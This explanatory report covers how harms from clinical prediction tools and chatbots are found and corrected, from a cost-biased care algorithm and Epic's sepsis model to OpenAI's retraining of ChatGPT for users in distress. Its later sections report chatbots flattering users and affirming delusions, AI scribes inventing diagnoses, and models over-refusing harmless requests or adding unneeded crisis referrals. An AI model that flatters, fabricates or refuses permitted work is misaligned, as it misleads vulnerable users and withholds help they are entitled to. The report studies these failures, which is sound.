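Harm can also come from using a sound tool in the wrong setting or for the wrong decision. A model developed on one hospital's patients may rank another hospital's patients badly. Somebody may also use a score for a decision it was not built for, which is a common form of unanticipated use. In either case, the score looks the same on the screen as it would if the tool were used as intended.

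There are several places to make a correction, and different people control them:

| What to change | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | Predict illness instead of medical costs | The developer |
| Threshold | Alert at a score of 30 instead of 15 | Usually the hospital |
| Alert design | Silence repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours | The developer and the hospital's technical staff |
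| Workflow | Have a nurse check each alert before calling a doctor | The hospital |
| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off | The hospital for its own patients, the developer or sometimes a regulator for everyone |

A hospital can often change a tool's alert threshold within a day, so it may try that first. But a new threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. It cannot make the tool better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, or fix a tool that predicts the wrong outcome.

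### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

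At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To simulate a cut-off without this gap, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race, so deleting race from its inputs could not have fixed it. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so using predicted cost to measure need understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers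 such as transport and work, and to worse treatment by the health system and lower trust in it, to explain the difference in costs.

Doctors could have corrected the bias when they made the final decision about whom to enrol, but they removed little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the result.

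To test the target itself, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
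| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. That seems worthwhile for a programme meant to help sick people.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The new scores were fairer, but because the test used past records, it could not show whether more Black patients got help or stayed out of hospital.

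Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. New York's regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using the score to judge who needed care. Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

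Obermeyer wants public health programmes to pay only for tools whose developers state plainly what they predict, so that nobody can sell a cost forecast as a measure of "health needs". He also wants tools tested on independent data, which a company he co-founded does for free. Such tests can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the least biased target in the cost case from the records of 1,024 patients.

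The health system that buys a tool also has to check it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer should have checked what cost measured, and for whom, while the health system should have projected who would get places and later compared that with who actually did. A federal rule of April 2024 now requires hospitals and insurers to take steps to assess whether their patient-care algorithms use information related to race, sex, age or disability, according to Fierce Healthcare. However, a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would have approved this algorithm.

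### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 18% of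 all stays, and only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

The cause was again the prediction target. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learnt to recognise sepsis at about the time doctors did. It also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Much of its apparent accuracy disappeared when the Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

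The model's results were also erratic at other sites, so something particular to Michigan may not fully explain its performance there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the area under the ROC curve in external tests. The lowest score is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022. It trained the new model on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

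| | Original model | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The redesign did better at all four sites, and this time the results roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But all four sites had tuned the model first, so a hospital that skips this step can't count on the same accuracy. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting.

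Most alerts were still false. To catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts, many of them repeats about the same patient. Silencing repeats for eight hours substantially reduces the number but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate, so Wong, Currey and colleagues also suggest a nurse's check at the bedside. The model is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that time. The study did not measure whether the new alerts saved lives.

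A redesign helps only the hospitals that install it. As of August 2025, almost three years after the redesign and four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one for live predictions.

### When a successful alert spoils the data

Hospitals' patients and treatments change, so a developer will want to retrain a tool on recent records. But the tool has already influenced those records. Suppose a model that predicts kidney failure after surgery flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 200 of those flagged would suffer kidney failure without extra care. Doctors give all 1,000 extra care, which prevents three-quarters of the cases, leaving 50.

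The new records now contain 1,000 patients with every warning sign and only 50 cases. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 5%, although it is 20% without extra care. If the hospital's threshold is 10%, the new model will not flag the next 1,000 patients like them. Doctors who rely on it will not give those patients extra care, and about 200 will develop kidney failure. This problem is called *contaminated labels*. A label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, and here the label "no kidney failure" does not show when treatment prevented it.

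Contaminated labels also distort monitoring. Suppose 100 of the 9,000 patients whom the model did not flag suffer kidney failure. Without treatment, 200 of the flagged patients would have suffered it too, so the model would have caught 200 of 300 cases, or 67%. Because treatment prevented 150 of those 200 cases, the records show that the model caught only 50 of 150, or 33%. A manager who saw that figure might switch off a tool that was helping to prevent kidney failure.

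Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) showed this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They altered the data for a published hospital model as if more doctors had acted on its alerts and prevented the outcome. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although the model had not changed. The drop was larger when doctors acted more often and when the treatment worked better.

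Contamination can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. The four-site study counts patients as having sepsis only if doctors ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, which then looks correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, and the old model had already been sending alerts, so switching models probably had little effect of this kind.

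### Ways to recover the truth, and what they cost

The first remedy is to record when each alert appeared, whether anyone saw it, and which treatment followed. Without this information, nobody can distinguish a false alarm from a case that treatment prevented. But simply adding treatment to the model's inputs can make matters worse, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

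A better use of the records is to estimate how many cases the tool prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues multiply the effect of the treatment by the number of people who received it because of the tool. In the kidney example, if none of the flagged patients would otherwise have had extra care, it lowered the risk of 1,000 people by 15 percentage points and so prevented 150 cases. The share of correct alerts is then

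(observed cases among flagged patients + prevented cases) / flagged patients = (50 + 150) / 1,000 = 20%,

instead of the 5% in the records. In the researchers' simulations, this kind of correction closely tracked the true figures. It works only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is right, which means accounting for every reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. No hospital can prove that it has done so. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it does not fit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

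*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes building the model from the start to predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. The kidney model, for example, could predict the risk under ordinary care alone. Such a model should stay more accurate when doctors act on its predictions, but it ideally needs data from randomised trials, which are expensive and often don't exist.

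The most reliable remedy is a comparison group, in which the hospital withholds alerts about a few randomly chosen patients and tracks their outcomes. This can harm those patients. In the kidney example, if the hospital withholds 50 of the 1,000 alerts, about 10 of those patients will suffer kidney failure instead of two or three, so the measurement would harm seven or eight people. With 50 patients, the risk without an alert could still plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. A larger group would give a more precise estimate but harm more people.

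Withholding alerts is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether the tool helps. A hospital can first run a new model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This gives it data unaffected by the alerts without taking away any help patients already had. Silent running is largely ruled out once doctors depend on the alerts, which is why the four health systems in the sepsis study could not run both models this way. A hospital could still withhold alerts at random from just those patients slightly above the threshold, for whom an alert matters least, but it would learn nothing about patients at the highest risk.

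Tracking patients' health avoids contaminated labels but leaves the cause of a result unclear. If kidney failure does not become rarer, the model may be poor, the doctors may be ignoring it, or the treatment may not work. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier substitute, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The substitute also needs checking, because a convenient substitute can mislead, as medical costs did.

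### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. This protects patients from careless updates but also delays good ones. Since December 2022 the law has explicitly allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA approves specified later updates together with the device. The agency's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

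- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the kidney model every year on new patients;
- a protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, the retraining method, the results an update must achieve and how it will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

An update that follows the plan and passes its tests needs no new submission. If the update fails the tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

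These plans suit routine updates better than unexpected problems, because the manufacturer has to foresee the change and the device must keep its intended use. A plan could allow yearly retraining of the kidney model, but not a new version for deciding which patients can go home early, even if doctors had already started to use the score that way. Flawed data can also make the tests unreliable. If the protocol compares the old and new kidney models on contaminated records, the new model may pass because it has learnt to miss the 1,000 patients who need care.

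Many decision-support tools are outside this system. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Hospitals then have to do much of the checking, but many don't. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, about 61% of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% for bias.

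Recalls give some idea of how often regulated devices need correcting. Of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, according to a 2025 count in *JAMA Health Forum*. There were 182 recalls in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing beforehand could have revealed some of the faults. The other 890 devices may also have faults, because a fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it. A model's gradual loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a wrong measurement on a scanner.

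### The mistakes that doctors fix quietly

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. It makes no recommendations, but later decisions depend on what it writes. The usual reassurance is that a clinician reads and signs every note. It is unclear whether scribes count as medical devices, so hospitals have a particular reason to monitor them.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried pooling individual reports by studying comments that doctors at a large American hospital system submitted through a scribe app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments. The researchers sorted the comments by topic with software and set aside 77 that did not concern safety.

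Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) were about medicines, including misspelt names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually reducing a drug. Others were about invented conditions, missing details of discussions about surgery, and statements attributed to the wrong person. In a separate survey covering several scribe products, some doctors praised the notes' accuracy, while others complained of fabricated diagnoses and examination findings.

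These percentages are shares of the doctors' comments, so they don't measure the scribe's errors. Only 55 of the 470 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 comments. The sleep medicine category, with 67 comments, seems to exist mainly because one sleep specialist was unusually diligent. Dai and colleagues also warn that a lack of comments doesn't mean the scribe is safe, because a doctor may correct a wrong dose without telling anyone.

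A direct audit found that errors were far more common than the number of comments would suggest. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 real and scripted consultations. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient's record would normally have supplied, 24.8% of the notes contained errors. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly taken it back. A clinician skimming the draft could easily miss this error because the treatment was mentioned.

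The audit used different products and no patient records, so its rate does not apply directly to the hospital. Audits also define errors differently. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in earlier audits but 23.1% in this one, and Fox and colleagues show that differences in method alone could produce such a gap. A hospital comparing two scribes should therefore ask how each supplier counted errors, or test both scribes on the same recordings.

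The hospital could also compare each draft with the note that the doctor signed. Dai and colleagues list this edit history among the information a hospital could collect. It would reveal the wrong doses that doctors corrected without reporting them, and the supplier could use those corrections to improve how the scribe handles medicines. Someone would still have to check a random sample of signed notes against the recordings to find the wrong doses that doctors left in the notes they signed. This takes staff time and requires keeping recordings of private medical conversations for longer.

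## How does a discovered harm become training data?

When a doctor corrects an AI scribe's draft, the supplier gets both the wrong answer and the right one, which is close to ideal training material. A harmful chatbot conversation contains no such correction. If ChatGPT has spent a month encouraging somebody's delusion, the transcript has many bad replies and few good ones, so someone has to decide what a good reply would have been and write it. OpenAI did this on a large scale for people in distress, and released a retrained ChatGPT model on 3 October 2025.

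### From written definitions to a new model

OpenAI describes five steps: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risk, and continue measuring. To define the problem, its staff wrote detailed guides, called *taxonomies*, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the wanted and unwanted replies to them. The taxonomies cover psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI.

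A taxonomy has to make distinctions that everyday language leaves vague. For emotional reliance, the distinction is between healthy use and an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI did not give depression its own category because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. This choice matters because outside testers found some of the weakest replies in conversations about milder signs of trouble.

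To measure the problem, OpenAI used test conversations, data from real ones and research with users. For validation, it had more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors write ideal replies, analyse the model's replies and rate their safety. Ideal replies can serve directly as examples in supervised fine-tuning, and ratings can help set a reward signal or check an automated grader. OpenAI has not said how much of the clinicians' work went into training and how much into testing.

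The mitigation step combined post-training with changes to the product, such as easier access to helplines and moving sensitive conversations to safer models. None of the five steps involves tracing the cause of the behaviour. If that cause remains, such as a reward for pleasing users, it may push later models back towards the same behaviour.

Two sample replies show what OpenAI was aiming for. In one, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The model thanks the user but explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In the other, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise, and suggests a professional, a friend or a crisis line. It then invites the user to keep talking. Someone who favours harm reduction would probably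 defend that invitation because the user is frightened and may be alone. But it could also encourage the reliance that the first reply discourages.

### Three ways of measuring the October update

OpenAI published three sets of results, which people often quote as if they were interchangeable:

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
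| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in replies that clinicians judged undesirable | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The automated scores and the estimates from real use compare the new model with the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, using about 1,800 replies in difficult conversations.

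The automated tests show the largest improvement, with scores rising from 27% to 92%. Failures therefore fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes almost any new model look good. If two equally good models each fail 30% of cases, but on unrelated ones, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 70%. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise to 92%, but it makes the size of the rise hard to interpret.

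The automated scores also measure agreement with OpenAI's own taxonomies. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, while two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. So a score of 92% means that the model follows the written definitions closely, not that 92% of psychiatrists would approve of a given reply. The estimates from real use are the most relevant of the three because they concern actual users, but they depend on finding very rare conversations, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

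All three measure replies rather than anyone's health, so they would miss a person who got worse while receiving replies that fit the taxonomy perfectly. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* uses patient health records from a large American medical system. Conversations with AI that appeared to make psychosis worse were most common among patients in their first episode, and many of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o. The study cannot show that the chatbot caused the deterioration, and it misses patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Finding out whether the October update helped anyone would require chat records and medical records from the same people.

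### How well the correction lasted

OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for new models, and within weeks the tests showed a decline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. It still did far better than the August model. Early measurements on live conversations suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

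The same results include a more worrying score: only 46.6% on mental health for GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model in the same family that reasons before it answers. OpenAI had planned to use this kind of model for conversations showing acute distress. Retraining the fast model had evidently not corrected the slow one, so a company with several models in use has to correct and test each of them.

The tests also seem to have changed. The August model scored 50.7% for emotional reliance in October's results and 68.8% in November's. On one self-harm test, October's results showed a rise from 87.4% for the August model to 93.3% for the October model, but in November's results both models scored 89.3%. OpenAI had warned that its new evaluations might evolve. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little unless both were tested on the same version.

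### Warning signs spread over weeks

A question about the dose of a common painkiller is usually harmless, but it is alarming if the person wrote the night before that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes for such cases. The company updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would connect warning signs within one long conversation. For signs in separate conversations, it introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier remarks that may matter in a serious situation.

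A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. Mental-health experts advised on when to create them, how much earlier conversation to consider, and for how long. ChatGPT keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it covers a slowly growing delusion like Allan Brooks's only if the delusion leads to one of those.

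In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe replies increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they increased by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many replies were still unsafe. A 50% increase might mean going from 40 safe replies in 100 to 60, which leaves 40 unsafe, or from 60 to 90, which leaves 10.

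In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary records a suicide note drafted for a novel as the novelist's own, ChatGPT may be oddly cautious the next day, and the novelist won't know why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without summaries. That is reassuring about the typical user, but a few people could easily have inaccurate summaries without noticeably changing the average.

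OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies and the grader counts an unsafe reply anywhere in the conversation. OpenAI adopted it partly because models were close to the maximum score on the older tests. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well on it as its predecessor, with no significant gain. OpenAI runs its safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from safety summaries.

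### Turning one incident into many examples

Brooks's transcript would make a poor training example by itself. A model trained on it alone might learn to doubt people who claim to have found weaknesses in the internet, but still encourage someone who believes he has found a cure for ageing. A developer therefore looks for the general pattern, which here is a chatbot that keeps confirming a grand discovery even when the user asks for a reality check. Writers then write versions that vary the subject, the user's way of speaking and when the warning signs appear, and pair each version with a good reply.

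They also need harmless cases that look almost the same. For Brooks's pattern, these might be:

| Situation in which the user writes "I've found a flaw that could bring down the internet" | Wanted reply |
|---|---|
| The user has hardly slept for two weeks and has no evidence except the chatbot's praise | Doubt the claim plainly, ask about sleep and suggest talking to someone they trust |
| The user is a security researcher with test results | Help to check the flaw and report it |
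| The user is writing a thriller | Help with the scene |

The sentence is identical in all three, so the model can get them right only by using the rest of the conversation. An experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that such close similarity in wording matters. The researchers took the words and phrases that set off refusals in harmful training requests, and generated harmless requests around them. "Inject", "drop" and "execute", for example, are ordinary words in database work. Models trained on these matched examples refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained on a general collection of harmless ones, and still became safer on harmful requests.

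Privacy is a reason to rewrite incidents instead of copying them. OpenAI filters personal information out of its training data, and tests for factual errors using de-identified conversations that users have flagged. But removing Brooks's name would hardly disguise a story that distinctive. It is safer to keep the pattern of an incident but invent the user, as Anthropic did with its artificial relationship scenarios. Invented users tend to be too articulate, though. For DistressBench, a public test, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, with broken syntax and sudden changes of mood.

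A developer should also record the incident behind each example, who or what wrote the reply, and which version of the taxonomy applied. Without that record, nobody can find the examples that need changing when clinicians revise a definition or a user withdraws consent. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of where its material came from. A language model drafted 4,613 marking criteria from clinicians' notes. The clinicians kept only 531 of them word for word and added 1,731 of their own, so they did more than approve the drafts. The model also drafted the reference answers after seeing the revised criteria, so their score of 98.7% is unsurprising.

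Finally, some cases have to stay out of training so that they can serve as a test. All versions of the same case should go on the same side of the split, which random splitting doesn't ensure. If a developer writes ten versions of Brooks's story, trains on eight and tests on two, the model may pass because it recognises the story. Rein and colleagues published half of their 718 conversations and kept the other half private. A model that does much better on the public half has probably been trained on it.

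### What a correction can break

The most common side effect is *over-refusal*, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In conversations about distress, the equivalent is giving a helpline number to someone who has only had a bad day. An outright refusal may be worse, because a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may conclude that telling anyone was a mistake.

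Over-refusal may come partly from how the training answers are written. A typical safety answer has a refusal ("I can't help with that") followed by a reason. In the experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the refusal statement caused much of the over-refusal. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests and rarely became less safe. A plausible explanation is that a model can copy an opening refusal without understanding the request, but has to address the request to give a reason.

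Another remedy is to train on harmless requests that look like attempts to get round the rules. For *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers had a model answer each such request four times and used one answer that wasn't a refusal as the training example. The model refused 17.5% of the time. If its refusals had been random, it would almost never have refused the same request all four times, but it did so for 9% of the requests. The researchers had no good answer to use for those requests and had to drop them, although they were the ones the model handled worst and accounted for about half of its refusals. Someone would have to write answers to them by hand, much as OpenAI's clinicians did.

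Wrong labels can cause over-refusal too. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score of 86.8% on hateful content and found that it came from requests to translate hateful text, which the company's rules allow. This mistake only lowers a score in a test, but in training data it would teach the model to refuse a historian who needs a propaganda leaflet translated.

A correction can also weaken a model's other abilities, since training changes the same network that holds everything else the model has learnt. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, accuracy on a set of about 4,000 short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and OpenAI has not said whether the work on distress caused them. Most of the model's other safety scores rose. A developer can limit such losses by mixing ordinary examples into the training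 and rerunning tests of unrelated skills.

A correction that is too narrow is harder to notice, because the developer's tests usually cover the cases it trained for. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, and a Stanford laboratory published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI (Common Sense Media, 2025). All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they still consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions that affect young people.

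### What outside testers found

Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that its models improved, though not necessarily the size of the improvement. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants pasted half of the conversations into the ChatGPT website by hand. There, harmful behaviour such as flattery and treating a delusion as true was about three times as frequent per turn with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. A separate simulation, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), rated 86.7% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation, the highest share among the four models.

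Kirgis and colleagues ran the other half of their conversations through the *API*, which lets software use a model directly and which most researchers rely on. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. The same API service also reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart. API results may therefore overstate or understate how badly ChatGPT behaves, and they can go out of date without any announcement.

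This uncertainty applies to the most critical of the outside studies. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental-health support workers in London. They scripted an everyday conversation about topics such as cooking and messages to friends, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five signs in the last message, while the other spread them over 21 turns in remarks such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each case, and they expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or spread out.

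GPT-5.5 met Peart and colleagues' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs of distress appeared together, but in 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick had similar drops. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%, so a large drop is avoidable. Peart and colleagues criticise OpenAI for claiming large improvements based on conversations in which the distress is obvious.

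The 3% figure comes from a harsh test. GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Only the reply at turn 21 counted, so a model that had already recommended a doctor at turn 11 got no credit. The researchers used the API with reasoning switched off and no system prompt or safety summaries. OpenAI runs its own mental-health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use ChatGPT that way, so switching off reasoning is less unfair than it may sound. The signs were also deliberately milder than the emergencies that OpenAI's May 2026 work addressed. The study therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, but it suggests that the training carried over poorly to people who mention their troubles in passing.

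Rein and colleagues found a different gap when they tested 25 models from many companies. Even when a model fully recognised a suicide or self-harm crisis, in 35.3% of conversations it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Most of those replies mentioned some other route to help, but 18% had none in the final message. The typical model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but 46% on calming the situation. One would expect this pattern if developers had mostly trained their models in what to avoid.

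### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for users it believes to be 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts just before the launch, and it repeated the same prompts afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. For those 201, the replies changed as follows:

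| The reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A helpline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Overall, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made after the launch. It had missed nearly as many before, so the new features mostly failed to solve an existing problem. The changes within individual topics were much larger. The share of replies with a helpline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. For 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource that the psychiatrists thought unnecessary. A model can evidently refer too often on some topics and too rarely on others, which a single overall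 rate would hide.

The institute's reviewers considered much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm or extreme dieting. But before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did, and replies were about half as long on average. If OpenAI had asked for shorter replies, the questions may have become rarer as a side effect, although only the company could confirm that.

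OpenAI rejects the assessment, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports its objections in detail. The institute had found that testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts without any alert reaching the linked parent. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute then found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation. It did not say how many accounts were in each group, which readers would need to know to judge the strength of the evidence. Two alerts did arrive within an hour on an older account with weeks of test conversations about crises.

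On referrals, OpenAI says that in its own, much larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed helplines to under-18s more often during the period. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's figure may include helplines that nobody needed, like those in the replies about attention deficit disorder, whereas the institute counted only prompts that called for a resource. OpenAI could settle the matter by taking the conversations that clinicians think need a helpline and publishing the share of replies that included one.

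The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI also updated the underlying GPT-5.6 model in August, so the institute cannot separate the effect of the teen features from that of the update. The institute also did not measure how much its raters agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though any resulting bias would presumably have made the rating more favorable.

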